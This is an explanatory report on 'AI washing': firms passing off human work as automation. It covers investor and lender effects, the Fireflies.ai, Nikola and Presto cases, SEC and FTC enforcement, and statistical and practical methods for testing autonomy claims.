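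Studies of listed companies have measured exaggeration more directly, by comparing what companies say about AI with what they invest in it. In *AI Washing*, Li (2025) examined 721 American companies between 2016 and 2024. Li used a language model to find passages in which managers told investors about current AI work inside the company, and used employees' CVs to count the people doing such work. More talk about AI did not predict more AI staff, even two years later. It was associated with a rise in the share price around the announcement, but over the next 180 trading days only the shares of companies with AI staff did better than expected. Managers whose wealth depended more on the share price were more likely to talk more about AI without hiring people to work on it.

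Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, found much the same in China with a different method. They scored companies by combining the frequency of AI terms in their reports with an AI model's rating of how exaggerated their presentation slides were. They compared this score with patents, intangible assets and spending on technical staff. The score again failed to predict investment, and the gap between talk and investment was wider at companies that had trouble raising money, as one would expect if the need for money drives the exaggeration. Shares in the companies with the highest scores beat expectations for three to six months after the disclosure and then fell behind.

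An AI model's assessment of a slide is an unreliable measure of dishonesty, and a company can talk about AI sincerely and then fail to hire anyone. Li also excluded technology companies, so the sample has no firms like Nate. But the two studies agree despite different methods and countries, which makes it more credible that companies' talk about AI is a poor guide to their investment in it.

Overstatement is still tempting even though share prices later fall, because a few good months are long enough to sell shares or raise money. Lenders may be no harder to impress than investors. *Dissipation of Debt Financing Privilege on Corporate AI Washing* (2026) cites research by Liu and Li which found that symbolic statements about AI made it substantially easier for Chinese companies to get bank loans.

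### What fakes do to the value of a demonstration

When faking is easy, even a genuine demonstration becomes weak evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows by how much:

P(works | demonstration) = P(demonstration | works) × P(works) ÷ P(demonstration)

Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 firms in some field have a working system. Of those, 270 can demonstrate it convincingly and the other 30 have bad luck on the day. How much a viewer can learn from a convincing demonstration then depends on how many of the remaining 700 firms can also produce one, through editing, rehearsal or a hidden operator.

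| Share of firms without a working system that can fake it | Genuine demonstrations | Fake demonstrations | Chance that a convincing demonstration is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 270 | 35 | 89% |
| 20% | 270 | 140 | 66% |
| 60% | 270 | 420 | 39% |
| 90% | 270 | 630 | 30% |

If only 5% of the firms without a working system can fake a convincing demonstration, an investor who sees one can be fairly confident that the system works. If 60% can, the system probably doesn't work. If 90% can, the investor has learned nothing, because the chance that the system works is still 30%, the same as before the demonstration.

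An honest firm can do little about this by improving its own demonstration. Even if every working system performed perfectly when demonstrated, the 39% would rise only to 42%.

### What honest firms lose

Suppose an investor would pay $100 million for a firm whose system works and nothing for one whose system does not. After a convincing demonstration, the investor would value a firm at $89 million if fakes are rare and $39 million if they are common. Common fakes therefore reduce the value of a firm with a real system by $50 million. Some honest firms will fail to raise enough at the lower price and drop out, which leaves a higher proportion of fakes. Dyck and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that deceptive start-ups crowd out better ones when they become common. The investor in Outlook Business complained that inflated AI claims already make investors more cautious about investing.

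Disclosing how a project uses AI can also reduce the money it raises. In August 2023 the crowdfunding site Kickstarter began requiring creators to explain how their projects used AI. Wang and Liang (2026), in *How to Disclose?*, compared projects that used AI with those that did not, before and after the rule took effect. They estimate that the rule cut the money raised by AI projects by 39.8% and the number of backers by 23.9%.

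Wang and Liang then ran online experiments with real Kickstarter disclosures and altered versions of them. People were more willing to pledge money when a disclosure was detailed, partly because they were less likely to suspect AI washing. A very enthusiastic tone had the opposite effect. A robot maker probably would not see a loss of the same size as on Kickstarter, because backers there also thought less of creators who left more of the work to AI. But detailed disclosures might well work better than enthusiastic ones for robot makers too, since their buyers have at least as much reason to be suspicious.

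Detailed disclosure alone can't solve the problem, however, because a dishonest firm can write one too. Wen and Guo draw on an old argument in economics that weak firms will copy strong firms' signals whenever checking is expensive. An honest firm therefore needs evidence that would cost a dishonest one far more to produce. It could let an investor use the product unannounced for a week and inspect the log of human interventions, or promise refunds if humans had to help more often than it said.

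Suppose 80% of firms with working systems would pass such a trial, but only 2% of firms without them. If 270 genuine firms and 420 fakes had impressed investors with their demonstrations, about 216 of the genuine firms and eight of the fakes would pass. A pass would raise the chance that a firm's system works from 39% to 96%. The real improvement might be smaller, because a firm that is good at faking demonstrations may also be better than average at faking trials.

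In-person visits also seem to help. Wen and Guo found that long-term investors, such as China's social security funds, used frequent site visits to identify companies that talked more than they invested, and then reduced their holdings in them.

### Fireflies.ai and the defence of starting by hand

Fireflies.ai, which makes software that takes notes in meetings, seems to show that faking autonomy can work. In *Fireflies’ founder Sam Udotong admits early ‘AI’ transcription was done manually*, Ngo (2025) reported on a November 2025 LinkedIn post in which Udotong described how the business began. He wrote that customers had paid $100 a month for an AI that was really "two guys surviving on pizza". He and Krish Ramineni joined customers' meetings as "Fred from Fireflies.ai", sat silently, typed notes and sent them out ten minutes later. According to Futurism, they did this for more than 100 meetings,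 after six other ventures had failed, and have since automated the work. By 2020, MIT News described Fred as an assistant that transcribed meetings and produced the notes. PC Gamer reports that the company reached a valuation of $1 billion in 2025.

The defence of this approach is that it tests demand quickly. If each meeting and its notes took an hour and a half, 100 meetings would take 150 hours, or about four weeks of one person's time. Building the software first might have taken a year, and the founders could then have discovered that nobody wanted it. After six failures, they had good reason to check, and finding out early also wastes less of investors' money.

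But the story is famous because Fireflies.ai succeeded, so it is an example of survivorship bias. Suppose 1,000 start-ups secretly do their software's job by hand, and 20 of them grow into large businesses. The founders of those 20 can tell the story as a charming anecdote. Most of the other 980 have closed, and few of their founders will boast about fooling customers. Albert Saniger also began with human workers, according to the government, and he is facing fraud charges. To find out whether the pretence helps, one would need the success rate of start-ups that do the same manual work but tell customers about it. If that rate is also 20 in 1,000, the pretence made no difference.

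Udotong and Ramineni could have run their test without pretending, by telling customers that staff would take the notes for now and software would take them later. They may have come closer to this than Udotong's post suggests. He wrote that they told customers an AI would join the meeting, but Briefly's *An AI startup's viral LinkedIn story* says they disclosed some human involvement. Even so, a customer told only of "some human involvement" would hardly know that Fred was a stranger listening to the whole conversation.

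A founder might object that people behave differently when they know a person is listening, which would spoil the test. Kelley hid his role in the calendar experiments for a similar reason, but researchers can explain the trick afterwards. Managers who have discussed layoffs in front of "Fred" cannot take back what he heard. Neither can others in the meeting, who may never have dealt with Fireflies.ai.

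The test also addresses only one of the questions that matter to an investor. A hundred meetings' worth of paying customers show that people want notes at that price, but not that software can write them. Nate ran the same kind of test, intentionally or not, and found few regular customers. A founder who tells investors "people will pay for this, and for now we do it by hand" is reporting what the test found. If the founder says instead that AI is doing the work, investors will believe that the company has solved the technical problem, which the test didn't examine.

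## What the law punishes and what it makes companies disclose

A company that passes off human work as software may be breaking the law. To punish it, someone has to prove that a particular statement was deceptive, and the authorities usually act only after investors or customers have paid. Other laws require companies to report certain facts, such as crashes, whether or not anyone has accused them of lying, but the reports cover only the events those laws specify.

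### False statements and forecasts

American securities law prohibits deceiving people who buy shares, and it covers private start-ups as well as listed companies. The authorities must show that a statement was false or misled investors by leaving something out. The deception must also be material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably have thought it important. For the most serious civil charges, the SEC must also prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, while for some lesser charges carelessness is enough. Criminal prosecutors must prove deliberate deception beyond a reasonable doubt.

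Forecasts are harder to challenge in court, because an honest forecast can turn out wrong. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 78u–5* gives some of them extra protection against private lawsuits. Investors cannot win if the company identified the statement as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without warnings, investors must prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false, so recklessness is not enough.

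This protection would not have helped Nate. It applies only to companies that file reports with the SEC, it excludes initial public offerings, and it does not limit cases brought by the government. It also covers only statements about the future, while Saniger allegedly lied about what the app could already do.

Many claims about autonomy fall between a forecast and a statement of present fact. Tesla's investors sued over statements that Musk and others made from 2019 to 2023, including that the company's technology was "capable of zero intervention drives". They lost in the Ninth Circuit's *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025), which is not binding precedent. According to *Tesla Self-Driving Lawsuit Remains Dismissed Following Appeal*, the judges held that the phrase did not suggest full autonomy, because Musk had also said that he still had to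 intervene. They treated some of the predicted dates for full autonomy as opinions. *9th Circuit Won’t Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the same judges declined to rehear the case in January 2026.

The court's reading is reasonable, because a car that has completed one drive without help is literally capable of it. But an investor needs to know how often the car succeeds. The ruling suggests that a company runs less legal risk by describing capabilities and target dates than by publishing a rate that someone could check.

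Legal claims by Tesla's customers have got further than those by its investors. Chiem (2026), in *Tesla Drivers Urge 9th Circ. To Preserve False Ad Class*, reports that California drivers have a certified class action over advertising that allegedly led them to believe the cars could fully drive themselves. In April 2026 they were defending that certification on appeal. The California DMV had already found two of Tesla's product names misleading, and it did not have to decide whether Musk was lying to investors to do so.

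### Nikola's truck on the hill

The best-known prosecution over a staged demonstration, that of Trevor Milton, involved no AI. Milton founded Nikola in 2015 to build trucks that run on hydrogen and electricity. In December 2016 he unveiled a prototype, the Nikola One, and said it "fully functions and works". According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*Former Nikola Corporation CEO Trevor Milton Charged In Securities Fraud Scheme*), the truck had no gears or motors. Tablet computers in the cab displayed pictures of a speedometer and maps.

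In January 2018 Nikola published a film that seemed to show its truck driving along a level road. The film-makers had towed the truck to the top of a hill, and the driver released the brakes to let it roll down. When the short seller Hindenburg exposed this in 2020, Nikola replied that it had never said the truck was moving under its own propulsion, Electrek reported. The company also pointed out that a third party had shot the film for a commercial.

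That reply might be literally true of the film, whose title said only that the truck was "in motion". But Milton had told the public that the truck worked, and viewers had no reason to suspect that it was rolling down a hill. The law covers misleading omissions so that a company cannot escape liability by making statements that are literally true but leave out important facts.

The authorities also had evidence of what Milton knew. The SEC (2021) alleged that Nikola's chief engineer had told him a few weeks before the unveiling that the truck would not be working unless he postponed the event. Milton went ahead with it anyway. A warning given before a false statement is much stronger evidence of knowledge than one given afterwards, like the "essentially zero" message in the Nate case.

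A jury convicted Milton of securities and wire fraud in October 2022. In December 2023 a judge sentenced him to four years in prison and a $1 million fine. The prosecutor, Damian Williams, said in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Trevor Milton Sentenced To Four Years In Prison For Securities Fraud Scheme* that "'fake it till you make it' is not an excuse for fraud".

The conviction does not establish that a staged film is a crime by itself. The scheme in the indictment began in November 2019, almost two years after the film came out, when Milton was promoting Nikola's shares to amateur investors. He was still claiming an early success with the Nikola One, among other false claims. In March 2020, for example, he said that Nikola was producing hydrogen for well below $4 a kilogram. According to the indictment, it had never produced any and was buying hydrogen for $16. Milton also presented as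 achievements many things that the SEC described as "at best, internal targets years away from completion".

President Donald Trump pardoned Milton in March 2025. Axios reports that Trump telephoned him with the news on 27 March, two weeks after prosecutors had asked for nearly $700 million in restitution to shareholders. Because of the pardon, Milton will not have to pay it. *Trump’s pardons wipe out payments to defrauded victims* (Reinhard and Schaffer, 2025) puts the request at $660 million and describes a Salt Lake City businessman, Liejo Supoto, who had invested more than $100,000 in the company. In September 2025 the SEC also dropped its civil case against Milton with prejudice, so it cannot bring the case again. The SEC's notice, *Trevor R. Milton* (2025), says the decision was "in the exercise of its discretion" and does not necessarily reflect its position on other cases.

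The pardon did not change fraud law, so another founder could still go to prison for the same conduct. But founders deciding what to say may now think punishment is less certain.

### The SEC's settled cases

Companies usually settle with the SEC without admitting or denying its findings. Nikola agreed to pay $125 million, according to the SEC's *Nikola Corporation to Pay $125 Million to Resolve Fraud Charges* (2021). The first settlements over AI washing, in March 2024, were far smaller. They involved Delphia and Global Predictions, two investment advisers that advertised AI abilities they did not have, according to Quinn Emanuel. Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking drive-through orders, settled in January 2025.

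| Company | Claim | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Nikola | Its prototype truck worked, among other claims | $125 million |
| Delphia | It used AI to "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big" | $225,000 |
| Global Predictions | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | $175,000 |
| Presto | Its product eliminated human order taking | None |

Presto's case is the closest to an autonomy claim. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), the company's own version of the system turned the customer's speech into text, and a worker in a country such as the Philippines or India read it and entered the order. The software then converted the confirmation to speech, so the customer heard only a machine. Workers entered every order in the version that Presto introduced in September 2022. A more advanced version, which Presto began testing in June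 2023, still needed them for about 70% of orders.

Presto nevertheless told investors that it had a "non-intervention" rate above 95%. It counted only interventions by the restaurant's staff, so if a worker in Manila typed in an entire order, that order counted as having none. If the rate had covered all human help, it would have been zero for the first version and about 30% for the second. In December 2023, Presto disclosed that the average was 85% even by its own definition.

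Some executives saw the problem, and in January 2023 one objected that Presto was reporting its accuracy to investors without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work". That May, Presto repeated in a filing its claim about eliminating human order taking. The SEC still charged Presto only with a violation that requires no more than negligence. Cohen and colleagues, whose law firm represented Presto, contrast this with the criminal charges that Saniger faced four months later for allegedly similar conduct. One possible reason is that Saniger allegedly arranged the deception himself, while the SEC found that nobody at Presto was formally responsible for checking its filings.

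The SEC imposed no penalty on Presto, given its poor finances, its cooperation and the corrections it had made. That spared the remaining shareholders the cost of a fine. But Presto had raised about $65 million in two share offerings while making misleading statements, and other companies could conclude that they had little to fear. A penalty like Delphia's $225,000 would not deter a start-up that hoped to raise tens of millions, even if it were certain to be caught.

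Until September 2022, all of Presto's units ran on technology from Hi-Auto, which also supplies Bojangles' Bo-Linda. Presto called the technology its own, and its executives understood that human agents provided some support for Hi-Auto's system. The order does not specify how much, and Hi-Auto may have changed the system since, so this does not refute Bojangles' 96% figure. But customers have reason to ask whether "no human intervention" also rules out help from people outside the restaurant.

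### The SEC in 2026

The SEC now brings fewer cases and says it concentrates on fraud, a policy its officials describe as "quality over quantity". Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) counts 456 enforcement actions in the 2025 financial year, reportedly the fewest in about two decades. The agency announced 122 actions in the first half of 2026, down from 146 in the same period of 2025, although the pace was rising by June.

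The SEC still sues over false claims about AI. In May 2026 it sued a Texan who had allegedly raised $12.3 million with false promises that included "proprietary AI-based trading bots". The agency is now less likely to pursue a case like Presto's. Sam Waldon, its acting enforcement director at the time, said in March that the SEC was not looking for people who make an honest mistake, fix it and help the investors they harmed. Since May, companies that settle have been free to deny the SEC's allegations in public, so outsiders may learn less from a settlement than they used to.

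Insiders exposed several of the deceptions described earlier, and the SEC can pay whistleblowers a share of what it recovers. Between January and August 2026, it awarded them at least $80 million. It pays only when penalties and repayments total more than $1 million, so an employee who reported Presto or Delphia would have earned nothing from the SEC's orders against those companies.

### Evidence before advertising

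US consumer law puts more of the burden on the company. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. How much evidence they need depends on factors such as the kind of claim, the harm it would do if false and the cost of testing it. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, and if the company has no evidence for its claim, the FTC doesn't have to prove that the product fails either.

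The FTC applied this rule to DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In 2024 the agency alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. The final order, from February 2025, required the company to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also bars DoNotPay from claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless the company has evidence.

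Later in 2025 the FTC finalised an order against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the tool was right only 53% of the time on ordinary writing because its model was trained mostly on academic texts. In effect, Workado had advertised a success rate without saying what kind of text it applied to. In August 2025 the FTC also sued Air AI, which sold software that was supposed to replace human telephone sales staff. That December, however, the FTC withdrew an earlier order against Rytr, a writing tool that could generate fake reviews. The Rytr case concerned what customers might do with a product, so the withdrawal did not weaken the rule against unsupported claims.

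The evidence rule works well for claims about automation rates, because a company can't have a reasonable basis for "95% without human help" unless it has counted how often humans helped. But companies don't have to show the FTC this evidence before they advertise, and the agency can investigate only a small fraction of advertisements. The rule also doesn't cover vague boasts such as "the future of housework", because they make no objective claim.

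### Rules about words

Britain and China have tried to stop carmakers from using certain words. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates two offences: using listed terms for a vehicle that the government has not authorised as self-driving, and marketing a vehicle in a way that is likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself safely and legally. The government consulted on the list of terms in the summer of 2025 and planned to have the whole Act in force in the second half of 2027, so on that timetable carmakers do not yet have to comply.

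The second offence is more useful because it covers more than a list of words. A film can give a false impression without using any forbidden term, as Nikola's did. But a list is easier to enforce. If "self-driving" were on it, a regulator could act against a supervised system called "Full Self-Driving" without first finding a customer who had misunderstood the name.

In April 2025, after three people who had been using a Xiaomi car's driver assistance died in a crash, China's industry ministry called in dozens of carmakers and told them not to exaggerate. According to press reports of the meeting, they had to stop advertising "autonomous driving" and "smart driving", and instead describe such systems as driver assistance and state their level. Buyers saw the change within weeks, whereas California took years to get Tesla to change its product names. But a ministry's instruction gives companies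 less chance to argue their case, and neither China's rule nor California's would show how often a person has to help.

### What companies have to report

The main federal disclosure rule is NHTSA's standing order on crashes, which the agency issued in 2021 and relaxed somewhat in 2025. It covers Level 2 systems and cars that drive themselves. Companies must report crashes above certain thresholds, and NHTSA publishes the data. The order doesn't require them to report miles driven, so the reports alone aren't enough to calculate a crash rate.

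NHTSA lets companies ask it to keep three items confidential:

- the version of the driving software and hardware
- whether the car was within the operating conditions it was designed for
- the written account of what happened

Without the last two, a reader may learn that a car hit something but not whether the system was supposed to handle the situation. NHTSA can read the full versions.

The crash reports show when a remote operator was driving, but they do not include how often cars received remote assistance. A rule that covers only crashes would also miss incidents like the one with the school bus in Austin, in which the Waymo hit nothing.

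California's disengagement reports, the source of Tesla's test figures for 2016, come closer to measuring autonomy because they also give the miles driven. But they cover only testing, so a company's figures stop when its cars begin carrying customers under a full permit. Advice from remote staff also doesn't count as a disengagement if the system stays in control.

Companies can also avoid the reports by classifying a system at a lower level. Tesla reported no autonomous test miles in California for most of the years after 2016 because it treated the software in its customers' cars as Level 2. Manufacturers choose the level themselves, so they can decide whether the rule applies. In April 2025 the California DMV proposed replacing disengagements with a broader set of figures, including system failures and cars that get stuck on the road. Counting stuck cars would be useful because many of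 them need human help. The figures would still not show how often remote staff keep a car from getting stuck, which Markey asked for and did not get.

### The trade-secret objection

Companies object that such figures would help their competitors, and courts have sometimes agreed. In 2022 a California judge let Waymo keep parts of its permit application secret, including details of how its cars handle certain conditions and when they hand over control. It is reasonable to protect these details, because a rival that knew exactly how Waymo's software determines when it needs help could copy the method without paying for the research.

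A rival cannot build anything from the number of times a car needed help, and annual totals for a whole fleet would reveal little about where a company planned to expand. The same reasoning applies to NHTSA's redactions. A software version might interest a competitor, and a written account could contain technical details that the company should be able to black out. Hiding whether the car was within its operating conditions is much harder to justify, because customers need to know those conditions to use it safely.

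Presto showed that a company can publish how often people help its system. After learning of the SEC's investigation, it disclosed in late 2023 what share of orders its workers were entering. That figure could not have helped a competitor build a better ordering system. A stock analyst who covered Presto had not known until then that people were taking most of the orders, and would have considered it when rating the shares.

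## How to test a claim of autonomy

Few companies disclose how much people help their systems, so outsiders often have to test a claim themselves. They need to find out how often the system succeeds and whether a person helps it. Ordinary trials can measure the success rate fairly well, but no single check can rule out hidden human help.

### Setting up the test

The tester should begin by writing out the claim, including the task, operating conditions, success rate and permitted human help, and asking the company to agree to the wording. For example, a shopping firm might say that its software "handles 97% of orders automatically". A testable version would be that the software completes 97% of orders for goods in stock, at any American online shop and at any hour, and that nobody at the firm or its contractors acts on those orders before the receipt arrives. If the firm objects that it meant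 only the 50 most popular shops, the tester learns before placing any orders that the claim is narrower than it sounded.

The tester should then choose the tasks, ideally at random from everything the claim covers. A company will suggest tasks that its product does well, while a suspicious tester may choose unusually hard ones and get a lower success rate than customers see. For a home robot, a fair method would be to ask 20 households which chores they did last week and draw tasks at random from that list.

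Both sides should agree beforehand on what counts as success. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues describe how three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and put the cup down so that it tipped over. Two considered this a failure and the third a success. They recommend that the person who designed the robot's behaviour write detailed criteria and that someone else do the scoring, because a scorer who did not write the criteria will notice where they are ambiguous.

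A test should vary conditions as much as the claim allows. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a robot program that folded a shirt in 13 of 20 attempts. After someone reorganised the laboratory, the program failed all eight attempts, even though the shirt was in the same starting positions. A customer's home will differ from a company's laboratory far more than the reorganised laboratory differed from the original.

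Finally, the tester should count every attempt and log every intervention, including the time, who intervened and what they did. Companies often give reasons for excluding a failed run, such as a poor wireless connection. Some of these reasons are fair, but the tester and the company should list them before the test, when nobody knows whom they will favour.

### How many trials are enough

A system that fails 10% of the time has about a 4% chance of completing 30 trials without a failure (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). Thirty straight successes are therefore good evidence that the failure rate is below about 10%, but weak evidence that it is below 5%, because a system that fails 5% of the time would succeed in all 30 trials about one time in five.

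Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, give the general formula for the number of consecutive successes needed:

n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R)

R is the success rate the tester wants to establish, and C is the confidence level, usually 95%. At 95% confidence, a system whose true success rate is R or lower would pass at most 5% of the time. To show that the failure rate is below 1%, the tester sets R to 0.99 and needs 299 successes in a row. A single failure raises the required number of trials by more than half.

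| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

The tester has to set the number of trials in advance. If a company can restart the count after each failure, it will eventually get 299 successes in a row even with a less reliable system.

Most claims allow for some failures, so the tester needs to estimate a range for the true success rate instead of using a pass mark. Suppose an investor draws 100 of the shopping firm's orders at random and finds that 88 needed no human. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit this sample, runs from about 80% to 94%. The firm's claimed rate of 97% lies outside it, so the investor can reject the claim. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because if the true rate were 97%, a sample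 of 100 would contain 12 or more assisted orders only about once in 20,000 tries.

If the investor had drawn only 20 orders and found 18 completed without help, the interval would have run from 68% to 99%. That range includes the firm's figure, so the test would have been inconclusive. Confirming a claim also takes a larger sample than refuting a badly inflated one. Even 97 unassisted orders out of 100 would leave a range of about 91% to 99%, and the investor would need about 1,000 orders to narrow it to between 96% and 98%.

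These calculations assume that the trials are independent, which they often are not. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, warns that jobs within one run depend on the state that earlier jobs left behind. A robot that knocks over a box in its third job may fail the next five for the same reason, so the tester should treat the whole run as one observation or adjust for the dependence. For claims about unfamiliar objects, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) notes that the number of objects matters, not the number of runs. If a robot picks up each of ten new cups 30 times without a failure, the 300 successes still cover only ten cups, and the robot could fail on as many as a quarter of all other cups.

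Robotics research often uses too few trials to measure success rates precisely. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) notes that researchers typically compare robot programs on only 20 to 30 real-world trials. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), reliably distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials of each program. *RoboLab* (2026) calculates that ten trials of a task leave an uncertainty of about 30 percentage points either way when the success rate is near 50%, and recommends at least 100 trials.

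Testers can reduce the number of trials by scoring partial progress and by using a sequential test, which analyses results as they arrive and stops once the evidence is sufficient. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) sets out such a procedure and validates it on real and simulated robots. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* gives an example in which 18 trials with graded scores established a difference that would take 80 pass-or-fail trials. Graded scores are useful for comparing two robots but less useful for measuring an automation rate, because the customer still has to finish any task the robot only partly completes.

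### What careful robot evaluations have found

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) follows many of these rules. In this study, Toyota Research Institute compared large behavior models, which are robot programs trained on demonstrations of hundreds of tasks, with programs trained on a single task. The team ran about 1,800 real-world trials, 50 for each combination of task, program and conditions. For each starting arrangement of the objects, a tester ran every program once, in random order and without knowing which was which. Between runs, the tester used a transparent image of the original scene to put everything back in place. Other staff rescored about a quarter of the runs and disagreed about success in only 2.3% of them.

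After further training on a task, the large models did better overall than the single-task programs and needed fewer demonstrations. In setting a breakfast table, a large model trained on 15% of the demonstrations outperformed a single-task program trained on all of them. The institute was testing its own software, but it owned both kinds, and the scorers had little chance to favour one because the testing was blind.

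The team warns that the absolute success rates mean much less than the comparisons between programs. It made the tasks hard enough for success rates of around 50%, so that differences between programs would show, and it could have raised or lowered the rates by changing the tasks. A company can change its headline figure in the same way. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (2026) found an average success rate of 91.9% on one popular benchmark and 10.2% on another. The averages cover different mixes of programs, but test difficulty probably explains most of such a large gap.

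*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) let the testers choose the tasks. At seven institutions, testers arranged any scene they liked around a robot arm, wrote an instruction and ran two programs one after the other without knowing which they were. They made 612 comparisons among seven programs. The researchers then ran the other five programs on each task too, making 4,284 runs in total, and ranked all seven on the full results. The ranking from the paired comparisons was much closer to this full ranking than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks. The full ranking used the same tasks as the pairs, which somewhat biases the result in the method's favour. Still, tasks chosen by many different people are closer to what customers would ask for than a fixed list.

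RoboArena would not necessarily catch a hidden operator. The programs it tests run on remote servers, and the tester receives only an internet address. Atreya and colleagues expect participants to host their own servers, partly so that companies can keep their models private. The study tested publicly available research programs, which nobody had reason to suspect, but a dishonest start-up could have a person secretly control the robot through its server.

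*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark with a better safeguard. It lists a result as verified only if the developer releases the trained model and its code, so that other people can run it without the developer's involvement. It also tests each program on arrangements of objects that the program's developers have not seen, publishes videos of the trials and keeps companies out of the official testing. Three people score each real-world trial without knowing whose program they are watching. But the benchmark uses only ten real-world trials per task, so its results for single tasks are rough. Many start-ups would also refuse to release a valuable model. They can still use the benchmark privately, but their results don't count as verified.

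The largest of these evaluations so far, *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), collected 5,699 blind comparisons over six weeks in September and October at 124 sites, including homes, offices and factories. Local testers proposed the tasks, and the robots had no special training for them. No program succeeded in more than 13% of its attempts in any category of task. The programs completed 30.7% of attempts at the tasks that testers rated easiest and 0.4% at those rated hardest.

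In a separate part of the study, Nguyen and colleagues trained programs on 100 demonstrations of each task, recorded at the test site with the same robot. The best program completed 84% of its trials on a single-armed robot and about 94% on a two-armed one. The tasks differed from those in the open comparisons, so practice does not account for the whole improvement, but the gap is still a reason for a tester to ask whether a robot has trained in the room where it is performing. Even after such training, no program completed any of the five tasks on a humanoid, though other humanoids with other software might do better.

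Nguyen and colleagues also count an attempt as a failure, with no credit for partial progress, if a tester has to stop the robot before it breaks something. This is sensible because a company could otherwise improve its score by having an attentive person stand beside the emergency button.

### Looking for hidden people

The researchers did not design these evaluations to catch people posing as software. A tester who suspects hidden workers should gather several kinds of evidence, because each kind can have an innocent explanation and a determined company can hide most of them.

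**Network traffic** can show whether a robot is communicating with something outside it. A remote operator needs live video, so a stream that starts and stops with the robot's task is suspicious. But many robots send the same images to an AI model in a data centre, and encryption prevents the tester from seeing whether a person or a model is responding. The traffic's destination may help to settle this, although a company can relay video through a data centre to an operator somewhere else. A lack of traffic is reassuring only if the tester has also looked for other connections, because a robot with its own mobile modem, or a radio link to someone in the next room, would leave no trace on the building's network.

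**Response times** can reveal hidden workers because people sleep, take holidays and handle a limited number of jobs at once. The tester should place similar orders at different hours and in busy and quiet periods. If ten workers each take three minutes per order, together they complete 200 an hour. If 300 orders arrive in one hour, 100 will still be waiting at the end, and the last of those will take another half an hour to complete. Software can slow down under load too, but a company can usually rent more computing power much faster than it can hire people.

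The tester should look at individual times as well as the average. If software completes most orders in five seconds and people complete the rest in three minutes, the times will form two groups. But timing won't reveal a well-staffed operation that works around the clock, and a company can hide the difference by returning every order after the same few minutes.

**Staffing and contractor bills** are harder to disguise because workers expect to be paid. If the shopping firm processes 10,000 orders a month and automates 97% of them, people must complete the other 300, which takes 20 hours at four minutes each. A contractor's invoice for 600 hours would cover 9,000 orders at that rate. The firm might answer that the contractors were labelling training data or answering customers' e-mails, so the tester should also ask for their instructions and shift records. Bills won't show unpaid or indirect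 help. The founders of Fireflies.ai typed customers' notes themselves, and some of the human help behind Presto's early units came through its supplier.

Raw logs can settle whether a product is autonomous if they are complete. For each order, they should record and time-stamp what the software did, which staff accounts opened the order and what those people changed. The tester should choose the sample, include some orders they placed anonymously, and compare the logged times with the retailers' receipts. A summary dashboard is much weaker evidence because the company has already decided what to count. Even raw logs can omit work done in another system, such as a chat channel where staff pass orders to one another. A short interview with the engineer who maintains the logs may reveal such gaps.

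**Cutting outside connections** is the most direct test. If a robot continues to clear a table after the tester has disconnected its network cable and blocked its wireless signals, nobody is controlling it remotely. A failure is harder to interpret because the robot may depend on an AI model in a data centre. In that case, the company could install the model on a computer that the tester controls. The test also cannot expose scripted motion, which needs no connection, so the tester should rearrange the objects beforehand. Nobody should try this with a car in traffic or a robot holding something dangerous, since the connection may be part of the safety system. A closed track or an empty room would be suitable.

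### Why rare harms need so many miles

When failures are rare, the formula requires a very large number of consecutive successes. In 2013, American road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

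A real fleet will probably have some deaths, and then it needs far more miles. A fleet would need 8.8 billion miles to estimate a death rate of this size to within 20%. If its true death rate were 20% below that of human drivers, it would need about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement. Driving that far would take the hundred cars about 500 years and Waymo's fleet, at its present four million miles a week, about 53 years.

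*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such calculations use the normal distribution, or bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection has little force for an improvement of 20%, because the calculation assumes about 100 deaths, but it matters for larger improvements. If a fleet cut deaths by 80%, Kalra and Paddock's formula would require only 177 million miles, which can't be right, because 275 million are needed even if nobody dies. An exact calculation gives about 580 million miles, with no more than two deaths. Waymo's fleet could drive that distance in less than three years. A fleet much safer than human drivers could therefore prove it fairly soon, but a slightly safer one might never do so.

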